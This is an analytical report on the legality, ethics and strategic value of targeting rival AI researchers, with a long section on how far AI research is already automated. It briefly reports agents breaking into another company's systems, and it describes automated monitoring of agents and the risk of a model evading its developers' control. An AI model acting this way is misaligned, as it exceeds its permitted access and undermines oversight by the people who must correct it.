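Most lawyers start from three tests in the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). To meet them, an act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against the other.

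Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, advised the ICRC on these tests and applies them to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks a scientist who helps build a nuclear weapon easily meets the first test, because just having the weapon would limit what the enemy dared to do. Most of the dispute is about direct cause. The ICRC normally counts only harm that follows in one causal step and treats weapons research as indirect. Schmitt would instead ask how advanced the program is and how critical the scientist's work is to it. He leans toward thinking Israel's attacks were lawful but says he lacks enough facts to decide.

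The ICRC's experts generally considered weapons scientists protected from attack, but some doubted that this could hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear experts during the Second World War. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that the scientists at Iran's SPND were such a case because they used exceptional expertise to develop nuclear weapons against Israel.

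Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). They found no confirmation that the dead scientists belonged to the armed forces, so they consider the scientists civilians and any deliberate killing of them a war crime. They believe few experts support the American position that key weapons scientists can be lawful targets.

The critics seem to have the better argument on the public evidence. Schmitt's approach depends on how close Iran was to a weapon, and neither the CIA nor Mossad believed Iran had begun building one. Working for SPND also doesn't by itself make a civilian a soldier.

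AI researchers would be even harder to classify as lawful targets than Iran's nuclear scientists. Schmitt accepts that scientists aren't taking a direct part in hostilities merely because a weapons program uses their research. That would protect nearly everyone who works on general-purpose models. An engineer who helps soldiers choose targets with an AI system during a battle could lose protection, but killing that person would do little to slow a frontier program.

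### What the American manual says

The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) counts as combatants members of armed forces, militias and armed groups, people who rise up against an invasion, and leaders with operational command. This includes scientists who serve in the armed forces, but not civilian scientists. Frazier incorrectly writes that the manual defines scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants.

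The manual leaves room to argue that AI researchers could lose their protection from attack. One factor it lists is whether a civilian's work is worth at least as much to the war effort as acts that clearly count as taking part in the fighting. A footnote quotes a 1989 Army memorandum that names weapons scientists as a prime example. But the manual also says that workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting generally keep their protection, and an AI laboratory is more like such a factory than a gun crew.

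Since a 2023 update to the manual, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information shows otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Lawfare points out that the 2016 version had denied any legal presumption that a person is a civilian.

### The Parks memorandum and the ban on assassination

In 1976, President Gerald Ford banned government employees from engaging in political assassination. Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" and extended the ban to people acting on the government's behalf. Ronald Reagan kept that wording in Executive Order 12333, *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981). The order doesn't define assassination, and a president could amend or revoke it.

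*Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (Parks, 1989), the memorandum that the manual quotes, was written to explain how the ban applies to military operations. Hays Parks was then head of the Army's international law branch. Frazier reports that the memorandum concludes an attack on key weapons scientists would violate the limits on assassination, but the memorandum says that such an attack would not violate them in wartime.

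Parks suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a civilian may be a lawful target if their country exempts them from military service because their civilian work is worth more to the war effort. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, where more than 90% of the staff were civilians, and to the Allied bombing of German rocket scientists at Peenemünde. "Attack of these individuals would not constitute assassination," he wrote. The manual's footnote leaves out that sentence and changes "more than 90%" to "more than 900" people.

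Frazier's conclusion is much closer to what Parks wrote about peacetime. Parks held that all citizens, whether public figures or private individuals, are then immune from deliberate violence by another state, and that killing them for political purposes would be illegal even without the executive order. His example was the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov, whom Bulgarian agents murdered in London in 1978.

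Parks made an exception for self-defense, including defense against an imminent attack or a "continuing threat". His historical examples were campaigns against pirates, bandits, guerrillas and terrorists. A company that trains language models is very different from these groups. The memorandum states that it isn't official policy, and Parks admitted that experts disagreed about how much a civilian must do to become a target.

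### International law in peacetime

Human rights law also protects researchers outside war. It forbids arbitrary killing, so a state can't legally kill someone merely because their future work might be dangerous. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A secret killing on foreign soil also violates the other country's sovereignty, even if its government never learns who was responsible.

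Some governments avoid the stricter peacetime rules by claiming that an armed conflict exists. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes how they have treated a series of smaller incidents as one armed attack, loosened the meaning of "imminent", and broadened who counts as taking part in hostilities. A government that feared a rival's AI could try the same arguments.

The June 2025 strikes show how far self-defense arguments can be stretched. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* accepts the strikes as a lawful response to an imminent Iranian attack, while an article on Völkerrechtsblog rejects the claim of self-defense. Israel could at least cite Iran's highly enriched uranium and years of open hostility. Merely losing an AI race gives a state no comparable evidence of a coming attack, and fear that a rival will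 one day be too powerful to resist doesn't make an attack imminent.

Condemnation doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. *Is Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (Pomerantz, 2020) reports that the European Union and former CIA director John Brennan both called the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh a "criminal act". Less than five years later, Israel killed many more scientists. The law may restrain governments less than the fear of retaliation does.

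### Can a scientist be morally liable to harm?

Under the law, whether a person may be targeted depends on what they do, not on whether they are to blame. Some philosophers think blame should matter. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive harm if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. On this view, a scientist who knowingly designs a bomb for an aggressor may be a fairer target than a conscript. Rehman quotes an ethics text that similarly argues that scientists who work on weapons may sometimes be "morally liable to direct harm."

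But liability requires more than a distant connection to a possible harm. Other people would make many decisions between a researcher's training method and a future attack, such as whether to build a weapon from the model and whether to use it. The researcher may not be able to foresee any of them. Killing the researcher is also justified only if it would help prevent the harm, which is doubtful if the laboratory can replace them within months.

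Killing a rival's AI researchers to prevent a catastrophe would require strong evidence that the threat is real and that the killing would reduce it. People who expect AI to decide the fate of whole nations may answer that even a small chance of preventing catastrophe is enough to justify it. If a million lives were at stake, a one in 10,000 chance of saving them would be worth 100 lives on average. But the rival could use the same calculation to justify killing the other side's researchers, and anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any killing this way.

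Dual-use work further weakens the case for liability. Two of the scientists Israel killed in June 2025 had published a paper the year before on neutron sources in a chain reaction. The results could help build a reactor or trigger a bomb, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *How to Kill Scientists and Get Away with It*. An attacker needs other evidence, such as work for SPND, to tell which purpose a scientist is serving. Even the developers of a general-purpose AI model may not know everything it will be used for.

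Researchers' freedom to quit also matters. Schmitt thinks a scientist whom the state forces to work on a weapon can still be a lawful target, but such a person carries much less blame than a volunteer. China's travel controls don't force anyone to do AI research, but they make it harder to leave for a laboratory abroad. If a rival could hire a researcher away, it can hardly claim that it had to kill them.

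A scientist's children are not liable to attack under any of these arguments. Israel bombed scientists at home in June 2025, and a baby was among the dead. An attacker who bombs a family's apartment at night knows who is likely to be there, even if defenders call the deaths unintended. Any delay to the rival's program would have to be large and fairly certain to weigh against these deaths.

An attack on researchers can kill more bystanders than researchers and delay the program only briefly. In August 1943 British bombers struck the housing of German rocket experts at Peenemünde. They killed a leading engine designer, but most of the dead were forced laborers in a nearby camp. The raid delayed the V-2 rocket by perhaps two months.

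### The objections to Rehman's last resort

Rehman suggests that American officials may have to consider assassination if a rival is clearly taking the lead. A desperate government might follow that suggestion. In *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, Tobey (2012) attributes past plots against nuclear scientists to desperation and expects a state that fears for its existence to ignore legal and moral objections.

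The moment Rehman describes would be a poor time to act. If the rival is clearly ahead, many of its staff probably already know how its best methods work, and killing a few would remove little of that knowledge. The United States might also overestimate the rival's progress, as the Allies did when they feared that Werner Heisenberg was close to a bomb. Acting on a similar mistake about an AI program could start a conflict with a nuclear power.

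Rehman worries that a desperate China might harm researchers in the United States, and he notes that others could apply the dual-use argument for killing Iranian scientists to AI scientists. An American policy of killing foreign researchers would increase the danger to researchers in the United States, because Washington would struggle to call them civilians while treating China's researchers as targets for the same kind of work.

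### Losing cooperation on AI safety

Scientists from rival countries can sometimes discuss dangers before their governments are ready to. Soviet and Western scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, and their discussions contributed to later limits on nuclear testing. Chinese and Western AI scientists have held similar talks, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they called for limits on dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

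Such meetings depend on well-known researchers being willing and able to travel. If either government began killing the other's researchers, many would stay home, and Beijing can already stop Chinese researchers from leaving. Companies might also stop telling foreign colleagues about dangerous behavior in their models, for fear of revealing who understands those models best.

Targeting researchers would also make a formal agreement harder to verify. To check whether a laboratory was keeping to agreed limits, inspectors would probably need to interview the engineers who run its largest training jobs. A government that expects the inspectors' list of names to reach a foreign intelligence service will refuse the interviews, as Tobey thought Iran might.

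Killings could also push AI research out of companies that publish some of their work and into secret state programs, much as the bombing of Iraq's reactor pushed the country's nuclear work into hiding. Outsiders would then know less about how capable the models were and how carefully anyone had tested them. A program that had lost experienced staff and was trying to catch up might also cut back on safety tests, which could make the system it eventually built more dangerous.

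## How much AI research still depends on people?

The estimates of delay so far assume that people do the research. This is becoming less true at the leading American companies. AI agents (models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps) now write most of the code there and run many of the experiments. People still choose the questions, judge the results and decide on large training runs.

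| Kind of work | What AI agents can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write most of the code from a request | Setting the goal and reviewing important changes |
| Running experiments | Carry out and improve experiments for days at a time | Choosing the goal and the measure of success |
| Choosing questions | Suggest sensible approaches to a question someone else has set | Deciding which questions are worth the effort |
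| Judging results | Find many of the flaws in a piece of research | Deciding which flaws matter and when to start over |
| Deciding on large training runs | Watch runs and fix faults | Deciding whether to start, expand or stop a run |

The most detailed figures on research automation come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own models and have a commercial interest in the results. Independent tests are much smaller.

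### What the two companies measured

Both companies used a framework from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI. The paper divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective".

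Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.

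Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The index may therefore miss some human work, because people leave few records of what they decide in conversation. It also measures the share of work, which can differ greatly from the share of value. If a research leader spends an hour choosing a direction that agents then pursue for a month, that hour is a very small share of the measured work. Outsiders may soon be able to check the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from other organizations about as much access as its employees have.

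People directly check only a tiny part of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action for safety before an agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reach a person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. But these figures measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours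 on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem in the same time.

OpenAI's "intern" also needs a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of this length without help.

### Coding

Coding is the most automated part of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at over 90% if scripts and experiments are included.

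A typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR raised this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's evidence on research automation.

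Somebody also has to check all the new code, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. It calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Its engineers had let all of those bugs through, so Claude can catch some that human reviewers miss, but the calculation doesn't show how many Claude would miss if it worked alone.

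Agents can also supply some of the know-how that staff used to get from experienced colleagues. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, a job that would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

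### Running experiments

Agents do very well when someone else sets the goal and they can measure their progress toward it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

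In a longer project, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't work as well on full-size commercial models.

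### Choosing questions and judging results

Most research has no score that an agent can use to measure its progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model has changed.

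The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. They did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

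The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those the researchers had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

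The agents were better at finding flaws than at acting on them. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections the human experts made later. However, the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed the design or started again. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the agents' own reviewer also never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

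Evidence from Anthropic suggests that models' research judgment is improving. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because the company picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The rise is more informative, since every model faced the same moments.

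People chose the research questions in both tests. Kirgis and colleagues supplied them in one, and Anthropic's researchers had already decided what to investigate in the other. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. That figure could understate the agents' influence, because a decision takes few words, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

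How far AI research can be automated depends on what kind of research advances the frontier. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, a program could advance for a long time with only a few people choosing its direction.

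### Deciding on large training runs

There is even less evidence that AI could decide on large training runs. OpenAI says people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and its actions in the summer of 2026 support this. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, and researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

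Companies may leave decisions about large training runs to people even if AI becomes good at making them. A large run can occupy a data center for months, and executives have to answer to investors and governments for the cost and the risks. The fact that people still make these decisions is therefore weak evidence about whether AI would make them well.

### Has research become faster overall?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. That may look odd beside an eightfold increase in code, but it is what a rule called Amdahl's law would predict. If AI makes a share *a* of a project *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

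overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

If coding takes up half of a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. The steps that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code or waiting for a training run to finish, take up a growing share of the time.

Researchers can also use the time they save to start more projects, which the formula doesn't include. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so the record isn't due to agents alone. METR warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that little will change until AI can do everything, because research could speed up substantially well before then.

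### What about Chinese laboratories?

None of these measurements covers a Chinese company. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's 26% therefore can't be used as an estimate for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which may have automated much less of their research or organized it differently.

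Chinese laboratories probably trail the American leaders in automating research, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China and Chinese models are somewhat weaker. Even a six-month lag, the upper end of DeepSeek's own estimate for V4, could matter a lot, because Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading 26% of it in six months.

Agents also use compute that a laboratory could use for experiments. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay. For a team of 300 working 250 days a year, that comes to about $45 million a year. A well-funded Chinese company could afford that, but if it is short of chips, it has to decide how many to take away from training.

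## Does automation make the remaining researchers matter less or more?

Automation can make the remaining researchers matter less or more, depending on how far it has gone. In a simple model, it first makes a laboratory less dependent on its staff, because the laboratory needs fewer people for the same output. Further automation can then leave the laboratory dependent on the few people who do what AI can't, and that dependence disappears only when AI can do everything.

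### A model with people and compute

Suppose that research consists of many tasks, that all of them are necessary, and that AI does a share *f* of them. People move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If *H* people could produce *H* units of research without AI, they can now support *H*/(1 − *f*) units, because each unit takes less human work. Compute limits output to *C* units no matter how many people there are:

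output = min(*H*/(1 − *f*), *C*)

The table applies this to a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough compute for 150 units.

| Automated share | People who can do the rest | Output they can support | Actual output | Output after a loss of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80, after losing 20 people |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 150, after losing 20 people |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 80, after losing 2 people |
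| 1 | None needed | No limit | 150 | 150, whoever leaves |

The binding input is the one whose shortage limits the pace of research. It is people before automation and compute when AI does half of the tasks. If the laboratory then lost 20 people, the remaining 80 could still support 160 units, more than the chips allow. It could lose 25 people before its output began to fall.

At 90% automation, the effect of losing researchers depends on how many people can do the remaining tenth of the work. If all 100 researchers can, the laboratory could lose 85 of them without harm. But the last tasks to be automated may be those that take longest to learn, such as deciding which results to trust before a large training run. If only ten people can do them, all ten are key persons, and losing two reduces output as much as losing 20 did before automation. They would probably also take longer to replace.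 By the simple formula for delay, losing 20 researchers before automation delays the laboratory by 0.6 months if it replaces them in six months, while losing two of the ten delays it by 1.8 months if replacing them takes 18 months.

A laboratory can avoid this bottleneck by training more people than it needs. It needs *C* × (1 − *f*) people to keep its chips busy, which is 15 in this case. If it trained only five more, it could lose five and still produce as much as its compute allows. Such training may become harder, though, if AI has taken over the junior work people used to learn from.

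More compute has the opposite effect, because a laboratory needs more people to make full use of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the half-automated laboratory doubled its compute to 300 units without automating anything else, the number of people would again limit its output. Losing 20 of them would cut output from 200 units to 160.

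### How much depends on the assumptions?

Dependence returns at 90% automation only because the example assumes that few people can do the remaining work. The model also ignores the compute that AI labor uses, although agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If agents used a third of the compute in the half-automated laboratory, its output would be 100 units, no more than before automation.

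The strictest assumption is that compute can't make up for missing people at all. In practice, a team that plans carefully needs fewer experiments, and a team with plenty of chips can try things it would otherwise have had to think through. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, *e*. A standard production function that allows for it, and gives people and compute equal weight, is:

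output = (½*A*ᵐ + ½*C*ᵐ)^(1/m), with m = 1 − 1/*e*

Here *A* is the human capacity from the simple model, *H*/(1 − *f*). When *e* is close to zero, the formula gives the same results as before. The next table shows the share of output that the same losses of staff would cost at three values of *e*. The highest value, 2.58, is one of two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

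| Automated share and loss | *e* near 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, losing 20 of 100 people | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.5, losing 20 of 100 people | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.9, losing 2 of 10 people | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| 1, losing anyone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stages differ much less if compute and labor can replace each other. Losing researchers then slows the program less when people are scarce, because compute makes up for part of the loss. But it still slows the half-automated laboratory, where compute no longer strictly limits progress and extra people would have added something.

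The remaining human tasks may not be strictly necessary either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most research that people can support if AI labor is unlimited:

upper limit = *H*/(1 − *f*)^(1/(1 − *e*))

In this formula, *e* measures how easily progress on some tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others. When *e* is zero, the limit is *H*/(1 − *f*), as in the simple model. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, ten people who do the last tenth of the work could support up to about 3,700 units instead of 100, so compute would limit the laboratory long before the number of people did. Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The baseline comes from a general model of AI automation, and values like it are based on how capital replaces labor across the economy, so they are weak evidence about whether a laboratory can manage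 without its best judges of research.

### Is labor or compute the binding input today?

Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, meaning compute replaces labor easily.

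However, larger models also need larger experiments, because a method that works on a tiny model may fail on a huge one. In a second calculation, the two economists counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, rather than its raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies shifted their spending towards experiments. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

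The data can't show which calculation is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the economists had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research compute, but if the ratio changed during the decade, both elasticities could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

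Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from economics to get a rough answer without knowing the elasticity. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% change in an input changes output by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. On that figure, losing 20% of staff, assuming they were of average ability, would cut research effort by about 7%, and most delays from this report's simple formula would shrink by roughly two-thirds. The estimate dates from 2024, and compute budgets have grown enormously since, so the share may now be lower. The rule also works only for modest changes and average employees, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of losing a key person.

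Large losses would matter more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that progress would slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly for simplicity. The two views can both hold, the second for small losses and the first for large ones. In the simple model's half-automated laboratory, losing 20 people does not reduce output, but losing 90 cuts it from 150 units to 20.

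Hiring suggests that companies still want more people. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though this includes sales and product staff. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more people or chips. That would require research effort to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They calculate that it has risen by about 9% per point since early 2025, based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff, a figure they consider too high. The increase per point seems to be growing, so it could later reach 15%.

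AI researchers disagree about what limits their progress. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected it to "drop out" once AI could do the work. Participants in five interviews named data instead. Two thought that AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. If they are right, the last key persons will be the researchers who can judge which ideas are good.

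The input that limits output can also differ between countries. Chinese laboratories under American export controls are more likely than their American competitors to be short of chips. In the simple model, a laboratory with 100 researchers but only enough compute for 80 could lose 20 people and produce as much as before. Restricting a rival's chips therefore reduces what a state gains by targeting its researchers.

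### From people to files

When an experienced researcher left a laboratory, they used to take much of its know-how with them. As AI agents do more of the work, more of that know-how ends up in code, records of failed experiments, and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copies the weights of a good research model gets something closer to a team of workers than to a set of notes.

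Suppose, in the simple model, that a rival has 100 researchers, no automation and enough compute for 150 units of output. If 20 researchers defect to it, its output rises from 100 units to 120. If it instead steals a model that automates half of the tasks, its output rises to 150. If it has compute for only 100 units, it gains nothing in either case. This comparison leaves out the chips the stolen model would need, so it overstates the benefit of theft for a laboratory with little compute.

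Stealing a rival's files, such as model weights, helps the thief but doesn't slow the rival, which keeps its own copy. When a researcher defects, the rival also loses a worker. A state that wants to catch up therefore has growing reason to steal files, but one that only wants to delay its rival does not. Stolen weights also become outdated when the rival trains a better model, while a good researcher can keep learning after defecting.

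Exit controls do little to prevent the loss of files, which can leave the country over a network even if Beijing keeps the engineers in Hangzhou. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the deterrence theory called MAIM, want stronger protection for model weights and list insider threats among the problems that technical fixes alone can't solve. As automation advances, the files employees can access may become a greater security risk than what they remember.

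### Fewer people who could leave or speak out

A program with a small staff is easier to keep secret. Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance each year of defecting or exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, someone almost certainly will within a year. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with ten it is about 10%. In reality people influence each other, and a government would pick its ten most trusted employees, so the chance could be lower. But each of the ten would know far more than each employee in a staff of 1,000, so one defection would reveal more.

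Automation makes it harder for a rival to recruit defectors, but it also removes people who might warn the public. Someone who wants to hide a dangerous test result from regulators needs fewer colleagues to stay silent. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that if AI performs key state functions, a leader needs fewer people's cooperation to seize power. They also warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because it uses its newest systems internally first. They suggest mandatory reports on automation and independent auditors inside some companies, which would partly make up for having fewer employees who could speak out.

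Foreign governments would know less, too. With few insiders to consult, an intelligence service might have to guess a rival's progress from its electricity use and chip purchases, and a frightened government could easily assume the worst. This is a concern for the future, because the laboratories are still adding staff.

### What is a month of delay worth?

The faster research moves, the more progress a program loses in a delay of a given length. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace could increase tenfold within about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research, if current estimates of the returns to research hold and no other bottleneck appears. At that speed, a program that lost one month would miss about ten months of progress at today's pace.

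The program would still arrive only a month late. The difference is how far ahead its rival would be during that month. The value of the delay therefore depends on whether the rival could turn a short lead into a lasting advantage, for example by disabling the other side's networks. If it couldn't, the program would make the same progress a month later.

Targeting people would probably achieve the least in the months when slowing a rival would be most valuable. A fully automated laboratory doesn't slow down when a researcher leaves, and it can replace lost AI labor quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that a laboratory could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other work.

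Acting earlier also has a disadvantage, because a laboratory with growing compute can make up lost work faster later on. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that research capacity doubles every year as compute grows. Under its equations, losing a full month of research one year before a milestone delays the milestone by about half a month, and losing a month two years before delays it by about a quarter of a month.

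### Is there a closing window?

A government could conclude from this that it should act soon, while its rival still needs people. Tadepalli's figures suggest it would have little time. He uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half of the time. In his calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR measured for the period since 2023, the automated share would rise from 50% to 90% in about eight months and to 99% in another eleven.

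Those dates are much less certain than they look. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and scores, and completing a task half the time isn't doing it reliably. Ranking tasks by length could also give the wrong dates for the tasks that matter most here. Choosing a research direction can be quick, so the calculation would count it as automated long before AI could do it well.

The window in which losing researchers would slow a program may also have closed already, if compute is what limits progress, and it could reopen if a laboratory comes to depend on a few people. An outside government would struggle to tell whether it is open. It would need to know how much spare compute the laboratory has, what share of tasks it has automated and who can do the rest, and even the companies find some of this hard to measure. Israel's choice of targets in Iran suggests that even years of intelligence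 on a small program may not be enough.

The rival can respond by automating more of the work so that it needs fewer people. Suppose the laboratory with ten key people loses two and its output falls from 100 units to 80. If it hands AI a fifth of the work that people still did, each unit needs 0.08 of a person instead of 0.1, and the remaining eight can again support 100 units. The delay ends as soon as managers accept less human control. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research may lose the chance and the skill to notice problems, including a model that evades its developers' control. An attack on the last experienced staff could therefore produce a program that is just as fast but much less safe, which would endanger the attacker too.

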